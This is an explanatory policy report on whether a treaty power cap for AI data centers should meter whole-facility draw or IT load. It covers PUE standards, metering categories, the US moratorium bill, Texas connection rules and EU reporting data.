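# Where to put the meter on an AI power cap: the whole facility or the computing equipment

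## What electricity an AI data center uses and how the overhead is measured

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) hold thousands of accelerators, chips built for AI calculation such as Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) or Huawei's Ascend line. The largest sites can draw more than 1,000 megawatts (MW), which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's growth, compares to the power needs of a city like San Diego. A power cap limits the electricity that one data center, or all of a country's AI data centers, can draw at any moment. Because accelerators need electricity to run, a power cap also roughly limits computing.

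Proposals for caps in gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) exist, but no treaty contains one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. The understanding that followed a Trump-Xi meeting that November concerned human control of military decisions, and according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement included it. Anyone who drafts a cap will have to define a metering boundary, which determines whether the cap counts all the electricity the site draws or only what reaches the computers.

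### The path of a megawatt, in and out

An example site draws 130 MW from the grid. The equipment below is in the order normally used in engineering practice, but the losses at each step are round numbers chosen for illustration.

The electricity arrives at high voltage. Transformers step it down and switchgear (large breakers) routes it around the site, and together they lose 2 MW as heat. About 20 MW then goes mostly to the cooling plant, with a little for lighting and offices. The other 108 MW passes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of converters and batteries that keeps the computers running through an outage until generators start. The conversion loses 4 MW, so 104 MW leaves the UPS. Power distribution units, cabinets that divide the supply among rows of equipment, lose 2.5 MW. The cables and busbars after them lose another 1.5 MW, and the computers receive 100 MW.

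The computers stand in racks, tall metal cabinets that each hold many servers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes a typical AI server as a combination of general-purpose processors (CPUs), several GPUs, working memory and local storage. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 18 servers with four GPUs each. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) puts the rack's power at up to 132 kilowatts (kW), compared with several kilowatts for a traditional rack.

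Accelerators use only part of a rack's power. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) gives a power budget for a rack of 36 Nvidia GB200 accelerators: 34,560 watts for the GPUs and the memory stacked beside them, 3,600 watts for the CPUs and their memory, 289 watts for fans, and allowances for network cards and losses in the voltage regulators. GPUs typically account for more than 70% of the rack's power.

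Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center becomes heat, which has to be removed. In many AI racks, liquid flows through plates fixed to the chips (direct-to-chip liquid cooling) while fans blow air over the remaining parts. The liquid passes its heat to a water loop that serves the whole building, and pumps push that water to the cooling plant, where cooling towers or radiators release the heat outdoors. If the outside air is too warm for that, chillers remove the heat with compressors, as a refrigerator does. The pumps, cooling-tower fans and chillers use most of the example site's 20 MW.

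### Whole-facility draw, IT load and PUE

Whole-facility draw is all the electricity a site uses, whether bought or generated on site, and is 130 MW in the example. IT load is the part that reaches computing equipment (servers with their accelerators, storage and network gear), which is 100 MW. The remaining 30 MW is overhead. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is whole-facility draw divided by IT load, so the site's PUE is 130 / 100 = 1.30. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. At 1.30, overhead equals 30% of the IT load but only 23% of the whole-facility draw.

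The example is close to the estimates for real sites. Epoch AI estimates that 99 AI data centers together have 15.7 GW of IT capacity and 20.4 GW of total capacity, a ratio of 1.30. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI models these figures from satellite imagery, permits and company disclosures rather than meter readings, so the ratio partly reflects its assumptions about overhead. For data centers at peak operation, it uses a PUE of 1.4, the average of two sources.

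PUE gained wide use through The Green Grid's *Green Grid Metrics*, a white paper that this trade association of IT professionals published in February 2007. An update from the same year, The Green Grid's *TGG Data Center Power Efficiency Metrics PUE and DCiE* (2007), cites a 2006 conference paper by Malone and Belady for the metric and defines it as total facility power over IT equipment power. It places the first measurement at the utility meter and the second after all power conversion, most likely at the output of the distribution units. It also splits the ratio into parts:

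PUE = cooling load factor + power load factor + 1.0

The cooling load factor is the cooling plant's power divided by the IT load, and the power load factor is the electrical losses divided by the IT load. In the example, they are 0.20 (including lighting) and 0.10. A data center that reduces its cooling power can therefore reach the same PUE as one that buys better transformers.

That paper noted that some cooling equipment already sat inside the IT equipment, which blurred the line between the two, and it listed comparison with competitors' data centers among the uses of PUE. According to *Data Center Metrics Task Force Recommendations V2*, a document from the US government's ENERGY STAR program, industry bodies and federal agencies met in January 2010 because operators did not always apply efficiency metrics clearly or consistently. They agreed on PUE as the preferred metric.

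The current definition of PUE is in an international standard, ISO/IEC 30134-2, whose second edition was published in January 2026 (ISO 2026). It differs from The Green Grid's version in ways that matter for a treaty. First, operators may not use PUE to compare different data centers, because weather, the type and utilization of the IT equipment, and the amount of backup equipment all affect the figure. A cap that applied one PUE to both American and Chinese sites would come close to this forbidden use.

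The standard also defines PUE as a ratio of energy, measured in kilowatt-hours over twelve continuous months, whereas the 2007 definition used power. A cap in megawatts limits power at each moment, and a yearly average does not show the peak overhead. Suppose the example site averages 1.30 over the year but reaches 1.40 in its hottest hour (its peak-hour ratio). Under a 130 MW cap, its computers can use only about 93 MW in that hour, so the operator must either throttle them or install 93 MW of computers from the start. ISO provides for an "interim PUE" over shorter periods, but a treaty would have to specify it.

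ISO names the utility meter as the typical place to measure the total, but the total also includes the output of on-site generators and the electricity used to produce any cooling the site buys. For example, a data center may take chilled water from a district plant, whose electricity use doesn't register on the data center's utility meter. ISO has the operator measure the heat that the water carries away and multiply it by the electricity the supplier needs per unit of cooling. If that factor is unknown, the operator must use 0.4. In the standard's own example, 50,000 cubic meters of water that warm by ten degrees remove 581,500 kWh of heat, which adds 232,600 kWh to the total at the default factor. A factor of 0.2, another of the standard's examples, would halve the addition.

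### Three places for the IT meter

ISO allows operators to measure IT electricity at three points along the path, and calls the results Category 1, 2 and 3. The table shows all three for the example site, changing only the position of the meter.

| Category | Position of the IT meter | What the IT figure contains besides the computers' own use | IT load | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (basic) | UPS output | Losses in distribution units and cables, plus any non-IT equipment on that supply | 104 MW | 1.25 |
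| 2 (intermediate) | Distribution-unit output | Losses in the cables beyond, plus any non-IT equipment fed from there | 101.5 MW | 1.28 |
| 3 (advanced) | Input of the IT equipment | Nothing | 100 MW | 1.30 |

A meter placed earlier in the power chain records a larger IT load, which gives a lower PUE. An operator who wants to advertise a low PUE has a reason to measure at the UPS, but an operator under a cap on IT load has a reason to measure at the equipment. If the limit were 100 MW, this site would comply with its meter at the equipment but exceed the limit by 4 MW with its meter at the UPS, while running the same computers. To comply at the UPS, it would have to cut its computers to about 96 MW. The meter's position also affects estimates of IT load made by dividing the whole-facility figure by a PUE, since 130 / 1.30 gives 100 MW and 130 / 1.25 gives 104 MW. A treaty that limited "IT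 load" without naming the PUE measurement category would leave a gap of about 4% in this example. A cap on the whole facility's power, with no PUE correction, does not have this problem.

The choice of category matters more at efficient sites, where the losses between the UPS and the computers make up a larger share of the overhead. That is presumably why ISO recommends Category 2 or 3 for any site that reports a PUE of 1.15 or lower. It recommends Category 3 for new data centers that control the power distribution to their own IT equipment. Meter error adds uncertainty in every category. ISO requires meters of accuracy class 2 or better, which ordinarily means an error of up to about 2%, or 2 MW on a load of 100 MW.

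Category 3 also requires judgment about what counts as IT energy. ISO includes the energy used by equipment inside the racks, including fans and pumps, so the electricity a server's fans use counts as computing.

### What the 2026 edition changed

The foreword of the second edition lists eight changes from the first, which dates from 2016. The three measuring points are not among them. The changes are these, with detail from the body of the standard where it helps:

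- New rules on what operators must measure at the boundary of the data center.
- On-site generation now enters in kilowatt-hours, as the generator's measured output.
- Different requirements for recording twelve months of total and IT energy. Operators should now report at least monthly, on a rolling twelve-month basis.
- Different rules on meters that show power in place of energy. Existing sites may use them only if they log automatically at least every five minutes, and must then report the result as Category 1.
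- A new requirement on electricity that a site spends to export other forms of energy, such as waste heat for nearby buildings. It counts in the total, and the operator must report a separate energy reuse factor with the PUE.
- A new requirement for cases in which the operator cannot account for the total or the IT energy as specified. The operator may then report only a derivative figure, not a PUE.
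- A variant of PUE for data centers in mixed-use buildings.
- More worked examples of "designed PUE", the projected value for a site that does not yet have a year of readings.

The most useful of these for a power cap is probably the rule on missing data. Under it, a figure with unmeasured inputs cannot be called PUE, and an inspector could ask for the same completeness. However, the standard does not set limits or targets. It is meant for operators who want to know their own efficiency and does not deal with attempts to mislead.

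### From a cap to an amount of computing

The definitions above lead to a simple relation between a facility cap and the computing that it permits:

Computing allowed = (facility cap / PUE) × share of IT power that reaches the accelerators × performance per watt

The first term divides the facility cap by the PUE to get the IT load, so a 130 MW cap at a PUE of 1.30 allows 100 MW of IT load. A cap on IT load needs no such division. The choice of metering boundary does not affect the other two terms.

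The share of IT power that reaches the accelerators is about 0.7 if the GB200 rack budget is a guide. It is somewhat lower for a whole site, because switches between racks, storage and management servers also count as IT equipment. In ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips uses at most 10.2 kW, so 400 MW would feed about 39,000 of them. Allowing for the network between servers lowers the maximum to just under 30,000. That is a large reduction for networking alone, and the lower figure may also allow for some cooling.

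Performance per watt is the number of calculations per second that an accelerator delivers for each watt it uses. It depends on the chip's design and manufacture, the type of calculation, and the power limit the operator sets. The 100 MW-scale study limited each GB200 accelerator to 960 watts, 80% of its rated power, because the whole cluster did more work that way. At that limit, each GB200 delivered 2.4 times the performance of an H100, Nvidia's previous generation. The same power budget could run fewer of the new chips, but total throughput was still 1.9 times that of the older cluster.

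With these values the example site has 130 / 1.30 × 0.7 = 70 MW for accelerators, enough for about 73,000 of them at 960 watts each. If better cooling lowered the PUE to 1.20, the same 130 MW would run about 79,000, a gain of 8%. Removing the overhead entirely would add 30%, compared with the 90% added by one generation of chips. The choice of metering boundary therefore has a real but limited effect on what a cap allows, and two countries with unequal chips would get unequal computing under either boundary.

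The relation gives a ceiling on computing at full load, not the work a site does over a year. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. The accelerators may be busy for less time than that. *From Chips to Grids*, by the European policy think tank interface, reports typical utilization of 30 to 40% in clusters that serve many clients, while cooling, networking and power conversion keep running. Partial load also raises the PUE. If the example site's IT load fell to 50 MW and its overhead only to 20 MW, the ratio would rise from 1.30 to 1.40 with no change to the building.

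## The case for counting the whole facility

A cap on a whole facility's power draw needs meters only where electricity enters the site. Few authors have argued that an AI treaty should measure power this way, so the case for it draws on electricity law, engineering practice, and research on verifying AI agreements.

### Metering from outside the computer halls

Grid electricity normally enters a large data center through one or two substations, where the utility meters it for billing. An inspector who wanted to measure the IT load at ISO's Category 3 would need readings from the input of every rack. The 100 MW example site would have at least 760 racks, even if each drew 132 kW, as Nvidia's densest model does.

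Another advantage of the utility's record is that someone other than the operator holds it. According to *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), utilities and grid operators can track a facility's total load, but in most jurisdictions nobody outside the company can see how that load divides between computing and cooling. ARI considers this a defect because a utility that doesn't know the split can't predict how a heatwave or a new AI model will change demand. It wants Congress to have the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, collect the breakdown. A treaty could therefore use a whole-facility figure that already exists, while a figure for the computing equipment alone would require new meters or new reporting laws.

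Grid authorities also have their own reasons to monitor a facility's total power use. According to ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), the body that oversees North American grid reliability issued its highest-level alert in May 2026 over the size and behavior of data center loads.

A utility bills by its meter readings, so it has little reason to understate a private customer's use. This safeguard is weaker if the government itself is cheating, particularly in China, where the state owns the main grid companies. A treaty would probably need its own sealed meter next to the utility's, but both could be outside the computer halls.

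A whole-facility meter can sit at the substation, which matters because governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors inside. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, warn that countries may see on-site inspections as intrusive and object on privacy and sovereignty grounds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that some larger data centers run a government's classified networks. A meter at the substation doesn't show which chips the site has or what they are computing. Minute-by-minute readings might show when a large training run begins, so the parties could agree to exchange only each month's highest reading.

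The total is also hard to falsify from inside the building. Computers can't use more electricity than the site takes in, except for what batteries release over short periods. If an operator hides extra racks in a storeroom, or feeds them from a circuit labeled as cooling, the IT meters miss them but the substation meter still records their power. A facility cap of 130 MW therefore keeps the computers below 130 MW whatever the operator declares, while a 100 MW cap on IT load holds only if inspectors have found every circuit that feeds a computer. The facility cap's guarantee depends on metering any on-site generation too, since that power may never pass the utility's meter.

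Finally, under a facility cap the parties would not have to agree on what counts as computing. ISO counts the fans and pumps inside a rack as IT energy, while the same kind of pump elsewhere in the building is overhead. The cap would cover both. The parties would still have to agree on where a site ends, but land, fences and ownership are easier to check than the purpose of a circuit.

### Checking the reading against satellite images

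Inspectors could check a whole-facility meter's readings against satellite images. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements surveyed in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), five include power consumption monitoring and six include satellite surveillance. The paper reports that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data center from other large buildings. A site that reports 50 MW but has enough cooling for 200 MW would give inspectors reason to ask questions, although spare cooling capacity would not prove a violation.

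The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that companies' announcements did not always match the activity visible on the ground, and it recommends satellite imagery as one layer of verification for future AI agreements.

Most of this literature uses power to find data centers rather than to limit them. Koopmanschap and Barten list power monitoring among the methods for detecting hidden capacity. Wasil and colleagues propose something closer to a cap. They would measure the total energy that reaches a data center and convert it into an approximate number of calculations to judge whether the facility exceeds an authorized size. A country could get the energy figure from measuring devices on the grid or, without consent, from grid data obtained through espionage. Wasil and colleagues caution that such coarse measurements may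 reveal only large violations.

Overhead is one reason a facility's total power gives only a coarse estimate of its computing. If an inspector knows only that a site draws 130 MW and has a PUE between 1.1 and 1.4, the IT load could be anywhere from 93 to 118 MW. Not knowing which chips the site uses adds a larger error. But if a rule limits only the facility's total power, the inspector doesn't need to estimate its IT load or computing.

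### Wenger's proposal for a limit in gigawatts

Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, proposed a limit of this general kind in *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a 2026 post on his blog, Continuations. He wants the United States and China to limit how many gigawatts of data centers they add. He argues that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, depends heavily on adding a lot of capacity, so even a rough limit would delay it significantly. He calls the agreement "coarse but verifiable" and would let other countries join on more generous terms.

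Wenger models verification on the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Countries would declare their data centers of a gigawatt or more. He thinks these are easier to find than uranium enrichment plants because they are visible from space and have clear power and heat signatures. Inspectors would also account for processors and memory chips, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material, and would visit sites, sometimes at short notice. Wenger hoped to use Xi Jinping's September visit to the United States to reach a deal. The visit led to talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

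Wenger's post doesn't specify whether its gigawatts measure whole-facility draw or IT load. Its emphasis on signatures visible from outside fits whole-facility draw, but the data center industry uses gigawatts for both. The two countries could therefore sign the same text and disagree about what it allows. If they agreed on 10 GW each, each could add 10 GW of computers if the figure meant IT load, but only 7.7 GW if it meant whole-facility draw at a PUE of 1.30. With 70% of IT power reaching the accelerators, the 2.3 GW difference would run about 1.7 million GB200 accelerators at 960 watts each.

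The word "additional" creates a second gap. A limit on new gigawatts does not cover existing sites, which can add computers without drawing more power if they reduce their overhead. If the 99 AI data centers in Epoch AI's estimates lowered their combined ratio of total power to IT power from 1.30 to 1.20, their IT capacity could grow by 1.3 GW, from 15.7 GW to 17.0 GW, and a limit on additional facility power would not count the increase.

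### The moratorium bill's 20 MW test

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. The bill would stop AI data centers from being built or upgraded until Congress passes laws on the safety of AI products, the distribution of AI's economic gains, electricity bills, the environment and local consent. Sanders's Senate office described it as a reasonable pause to ensure the safety of humanity (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The ban is domestic, involves no treaty, and would not limit how much power existing sites may use. The Associated Press considered it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026).

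The bill is still useful for a treaty because its drafters had to define an AI data center in terms that officials could check. The definition in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers all the buildings and equipment that the same owner or operator controls on one site or on connected sites, so a company cannot divide a campus among subsidiaries to stay below a threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has the same definition.

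A site of this kind then qualifies in one of two ways:

- It develops or operates AI models "at scale". This test has no minimum power, and the bill does not define "at scale".
- Its maximum rated capacity or its total peak load exceeds 20 MW, and it also has either equipment to deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack or cooling that brings liquid to the hardware.

The 20 MW threshold applies to the whole site, including cooling. Because it uses peak load, low average overhead for the year doesn't help an operator whose overhead is high in summer. For example, a site with 15 MW of computers that draws 1.40 times that much power in its peak hour reaches 21 MW and exceeds the threshold. At 1.20 times, it draws 18 MW and stays below, unless its rated capacity is over 20 MW. Site design therefore affects which data centers the test covers, but a few borderline cases matter little for a construction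 ban.

The bill uses its rack and cooling conditions to separate AI from other computing without examining workloads. The 20 kW figure is well above the power of a traditional rack and well below that of an NVL72. An official can check either condition from electrical drawings or in a single visit, which takes more work than reading a substation meter but much less than continuously monitoring the machines. The bill would let the Secretary of Energy carry out inspections and issue subpoenas.

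### Texas and other states with thresholds on total load

In Texas, companies were asking to connect very large loads, sometimes with similar requests in several places, and utilities risked building lines for customers who never arrived. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in 2025, directs the state's utility commission to set connection standards that support business development while limiting wasted infrastructure costs and keeping the grid reliable. The standards apply to customers in the region of ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, who request a new or expanded connection where "the total load at a single site" would exceed a threshold. The commission must set that threshold at 75 MW unless it finds that a lower one is necessary.

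A site above 75 MW can still connect, so the threshold is not a cap. The customer has to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the land, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. The threshold applies regardless of how the site uses the electricity, so a steel mill would count just as a data center does.

The law also shows that the point where a utility measures a site can be used for enforcement. Utilities must have a protocol for cutting power to most new transmission-voltage loads when the grid is short of power, and any necessary equipment must be in place before the load is connected. A treaty body could use the same arrangement to hold a site to its cap or disconnect it. Under an IT cap, cutting the supply would still work as a last resort, but it would not enforce the limit precisely, since the supply also feeds the cooling.

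In a grid emergency, ERCOT may have a large customer either reduce its load or switch to its backup generators. Both relieve the grid, but with generators all the computers keep running. A treaty that copied the Texas boundary to limit computing would therefore have to add the generators' output to the total.

Other states also regulate by load at the connection. Idaho National Laboratory's *Power System Implications of Operating Large Loads* (2025) lists several examples, all concerned with who pays for the grid or who supplies the power:

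| State | Threshold | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | More than 100 MW | The customer pays the full cost of grid upgrades made to serve it |
| Utah | More than 50 MW | The customer may negotiate a power contract outside the usual regulated model |
| Ohio (AEP Ohio utility) | More than 25 MW | Data centers sign 12-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve |

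West Virginia and the European Union are exceptions. West Virginia's 2025 law offers exemptions to data centers with at least 90 MW of "critical IT load", and the EU's reporting rules also use an IT-based threshold. The pattern of measuring whole facilities makes sense because a state worried about its grid has no reason to care how a facility uses its electricity. The pattern is therefore good evidence that authorities can administer a whole-facility boundary, but weak evidence that the boundary is right for limiting AI.

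### The reward for efficient cooling

Under a facility cap, an operator can use the power it saves on cooling for computing. If the example site, with its 130 MW cap, installs better cooling and cuts its overhead from 30 MW to 20 MW, it frees 10 MW. New computers need some cooling too, so at the new PUE of 1.20 the operator can add 8.3 MW of IT load and use the other 1.7 MW for their overhead, which brings the site back to 130 MW.

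Under a 100 MW cap on IT load, the operator can't add computers after making the same investment, so the site's draw falls to 120 MW and the operator buys up to 87,600 MWh less electricity a year. That is still a reason to improve the cooling, but a weaker one if computing is worth more than the electricity it uses, as it presumably is to an operator that has reached its cap.

The facility cap's incentive is good for energy policy. The grid has to supply no more than a fixed maximum, the regulator doesn't need to specify any cooling technology, and operators get more work from each megawatt. ARI hopes for a similar effect from disclosure alone, and compares it to fuel economy standards for cars. A facility cap would probably do more, because an operator at its limit would gain capacity as well as a better reputation. But it would not reduce total electricity use, because the operator would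 use the saved power to run more computers.

The same incentive weakens a limit on computing. If a site's PUE falls from P₀ to P₁ under a fixed facility cap, its permitted IT load grows by a factor of P₀ / P₁. Going from 1.30 to 1.10, for example, adds 18%. This increase is within the rules and doesn't change the substation meter reading. The operator still has to buy the accelerators and fit them into the building with enough power distribution, which takes time and money.

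Under a facility cap, an operator can add computers by improving its cooling, but the IT load can never exceed the cap. The gain is smaller than that from a new generation of chips, which a cap on IT load wouldn't prevent either. Negotiators could also allow for better cooling in advance. To keep a site to 100 MW of computers, they could set the facility cap at 105 MW, assuming that no operator will achieve a PUE below 1.05. But a site with a PUE of 1.30 could then run only 81 MW of computers, and its owner might not accept losing that capacity as a precaution against more efficient competitors.

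### The objection that much of the load is not AI

A facility cap also counts electricity for web hosting, data storage and ordinary cloud services. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes this objection to regulating data centers instead of chips. A rule for every site above about 5 MW would cover hundreds or thousands of data centers, most of them without AI chips. The paper cites a 2024 Goldman Sachs figure that more than 80% of data center power went to non-AI work. That share has probably fallen since, because companies have built so much AI capacity, but the objection still applies to a cap on all of a country's data centers.

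Metering only the computing equipment would not solve this, since servers for email and storage are IT load too. To leave them out, the parties would have to meter accelerators separately or inspect workloads. The objection therefore supports counting chips but gives little reason to prefer IT load to whole-facility draw.

A facility cap can avoid most of the problem by covering only sites that meet a definition like the moratorium bill's. A 20 MW threshold is above the minimum size that satellites reliably detect, and the rack and cooling conditions would exclude many conventional data centers. All electricity at a covered site would count, so an operator could not escape the cap by calling its AI servers cloud servers.

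Suppose the example site is mixed, with 30 of its 100 MW of IT load serving ordinary cloud customers. The operator could move those customers to a conventional data center outside the cap and fill the space with accelerators, raising the site's AI load from 70 MW to 100 MW. An IT cap would permit the same move. A negotiator should therefore treat the whole capped amount as potential AI computing, even if some of it serves other purposes when the agreement is signed.

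### The objection that the cap favors cool sites

Equal facility caps allow more computing where the air is cool or the cooling plant is better, so they favor the country with more efficient data centers. Estimating the size of that advantage between China and the United States requires data about actual sites. This is a serious objection to facility caps in any treaty meant to give both sides equal computing.

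One reply is that operators can reduce their overhead by buying better cooling equipment or by building in the cold regions that both countries have. This works best for new sites, because an operator with a finished campus in a hot region can't move it and would have to accept the higher overhead or pay for a refit. The reply is also more convincing for a cap meant to limit strain on the grid, where rewarding efficient operators is part of the aim.

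The parties could also keep metering whole facilities but agree on unequal caps. If one country's data centers had an average PUE of 1.20 and the other's 1.30, caps of 12 GW and 13 GW would each allow 10 GW of IT load. Inspectors would still read only the total at each site, and the governments would have to estimate each other's overhead just once, during the negotiations. If the second country later lowered its average PUE to 1.20, its 13 GW cap would support 10.8 GW of IT load, so the first country would probably insist on a date for renegotiating the caps.

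## The case for counting only the computing equipment

A cap on a whole facility's power allows more computing at sites with cool climates or efficient cooling. If a treaty aims to limit computing, that advantage is unrelated to its goal, and a cap on IT load removes most of it. Support for an IT cap comes from arithmetic, an EU reporting law, industry practice and research on verifying AI agreements.

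The EU's planned efficiency grades for data centers show how much the computing allowed under a facility cap could vary. According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), the best grade requires a PUE of 1.15 or less and the worst applies above 1.9. Under a 130 MW facility cap, a site at 1.15 could run 113 MW of computers, while a site at 1.9 could run only 68 MW. New AI sites are probably far below 1.9, but even a site at 1.15 could run 17% more than one at 1.35. Under a 100 MW cap on IT load, all of these sites could run 100 MW of computers.

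The noise also changes over the year. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* attributes seasonal swings in PUE to climate. Cooler regions use free cooling, which releases heat to outside air or water without running compressors, while warmer ones depend on chillers. Old buildings and poor insulation also raise the cooling load. The example site's computers had to drop to 93 MW in its hottest hour under a facility cap, but could stay at 100 MW all year under an IT cap.

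Negotiators would also have less to settle. They would not need to estimate each other's overhead, as they would to set unequal facility caps, or reopen the agreement when one country's cooling improved. Some cooling would still count, because the fans inside servers are part of IT load.

### The EU's 500 kW rule

The main legal precedent is the EU's reporting scheme for data centers. The Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires operators to report their energy performance, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. The scheme covers data centers with an "installed information technology power demand" of at least 500 kW. Four NVL72 racks at full power would reach that threshold.

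Installed IT power demand is the sum of the nominal power of all the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. The operator can calculate it from an inventory, without a meter. An operator who cannot determine the sum may instead report the rated IT load, which is the largest IT load that the site's power distribution and cooling can support at the service availability the operator wants. The operator has to state which figure it used. If either figure changed during the year, the operator reports a weighted average.

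Operators measure the IT equipment's annual energy separately from the site's total. They measure it at every UPS that supplies the equipment, which is the earliest of ISO's three measuring positions on the power path, so the figure includes some losses. A site without a UPS can measure at its distribution units or at another point that it specifies. For total energy, operators measure every supply where it enters the site and report backup generators separately. They must also keep a record of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years, which would be useful to a treaty inspector.

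The scheme would need changes to be a good template for a cap. The returns give energy per year, so a site that ran 100 MW of computers all year would report the same 876 GWh as one that ran 80 MW for six months and 120 MW for the other six. Each data center on a campus also reports separately, whereas the American moratorium bill adds up everything one owner controls on connected sites.

Under the regulation, operators also report the computing capacity of their servers, which a treaty might use instead of power. However, the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a technical report by a team of consultants, found that this measure may have been too vague and could not capture the performance of GPU-based servers. Power is a cruder measure, but it works for any kind of chip.

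The Commission announced changes to the scheme in September 2026. According to the National Law Review, operators would measure IT energy closer to the equipment, which would exclude some of the losses from the IT figure but probably require more meters. The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object to the new regulation.

### How complete the EU returns have been

In the first reporting round, 770 data centers sent in data, about 35% of the 2,199 that the European Commission's consultants estimated to exist in the EU. The estimate includes sites below the 500 kW reporting threshold, and nobody has a count of those above it, so the compliance rate is unknown. Germany had 335 returns for an estimated 456 sites, Ireland had 18 for 123, and Sweden had 7 for 103. Six member states had none. Only 55 of the reporting sites had more than 10 MW of installed IT power, the size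 that would matter most to an AI treaty.

Among the sites that did report, 96.3% gave a usable figure for IT energy and 96.9% gave one for total energy. This is fairly good evidence that operators can meter IT load at the UPS about as easily as they can meter the whole site. It provides little evidence about metering at the racks, and a figure counted as usable as long as the operator entered something other than an impossible zero.

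Dutch data are less encouraging. The Uptime Institute (2025), a data center research and certification company, found that 27% of the Dutch facilities in the scheme reported neither their total energy use nor that of their IT equipment. Those facilities had 48% of the reported floor space, so they were on average about two and a half times as large as the rest. A treaty could not work with such gaps concentrated in the largest sites.

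The consultants also tested whether the figures were plausible, and 76.8% of sites passed overall. Sites did worst on "full load hours", normally a site's annual energy divided by its installed power. A year has 8,760 hours, so a higher result means one of the two figures is wrong. The consultants flagged 183 sites on this test, many with results above 8,760 hours or below 50.

The EU averages suggest the same problem. The average site reported 17,075 kW of installed IT power, but its IT energy use equals a steady load of about 1,760 kW, or 10% of installed power. The same ratio calculated from the medians is a more believable 48%. A few operators entering watts instead of kilowatts could explain the difference.

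Some operators could not report because they do not own the computers. In a colocation data center, customers install their own servers in rented space, and 54% of the reporting sites were of this type. The consultants note that the landlord may have no access to its customers' data, or that a contract may forbid sharing it. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE argues in its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) that the returns so far are not robust enough to support minimum performance standards. A cap with penalties would need better data than these returns provide.

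### IT megawatts and total megawatts in the industry

Negotiators who chose IT load would be adopting a unit that much of the industry already uses. Wholesale data center leases usually state the power available to the tenant's equipment, often called "critical load", and the landlord provides cooling on top of it. The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA) also describes Europe's capacity as IT power in its *State of European Data Centres 2026* (2026), and MUFG's *Europe Data Center Market* (2026), a bank's market report, notes that the association's colocation figures exclude cooling.

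Utilities and the Texas connection law count total load, so the example site could appear as 100 MW in a lease and 130 MW in a grid application. Enlit's *Europe’s data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion* cites EUDCA in putting European IT capacity at 14,784 MW in 2025, up from 10,539 MW in 2023. At the EU average PUE of 1.36 given by eu-LISA, the EU's agency for large IT systems, the total load for 2025 would be about 20.1 GW, or more on a hot day.

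For the AI sites it tracks, Epoch AI publishes totals of 15.7 GW of IT capacity and 20.4 GW of facility power. Applying its PUE for peak operation to the IT figure would instead give 22.0 GW of facility power. A treaty that took its starting point from public trackers would have to choose between these conversions, which differ by 1.6 GW.

### All IT equipment, AI servers or accelerators

An IT cap could cover all computing equipment, only the servers that contain accelerators, or only the accelerators. The table applies each version to the example site. The 70 MW for accelerators comes from the 0.7 share used earlier, and the 90 MW for AI servers is assumed for illustration.

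| What the cap covers | What it leaves out | Meters needed | Load at the example site |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IT equipment | Overhead only | At each UPS output, or at the input of each rack | 100 MW |
| AI servers | Storage, ordinary servers, and switches in separate racks | At the input of each AI rack, or on circuits that feed only AI racks | 90 MW |
| Accelerators | Also host processors, server fans and network cards | At each accelerator, about 73,000 of them | 70 MW |

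A cap on all IT equipment is the easiest version to administer, because inspectors do not have to decide which computers are for AI. But as under a facility cap, the operator could move ordinary servers elsewhere and use their power for accelerators.

A cap that counts only AI servers would exclude ordinary cloud and storage services, but inspectors would have to identify the servers with accelerators, and the operator might have to rewire rooms where AI and other servers share a circuit. The parties would also have to decide whether to count the network that connects the AI racks. Large training runs need it, but its switches often stand in separate racks.

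Counting only accelerators comes closest to limiting AI computing itself, since it excludes the most equipment that does no AI calculation. But the parties would need a list of chips that count, and they would have to update it as new chips appeared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points to American export controls, which already separate AI chips from others, as a model. The parties would also have to decide whether to count the memory stacked beside each chip and the losses in the voltage regulators that feed it. An operator could still do some AI work on general-purpose processors, which the cap would ignore.

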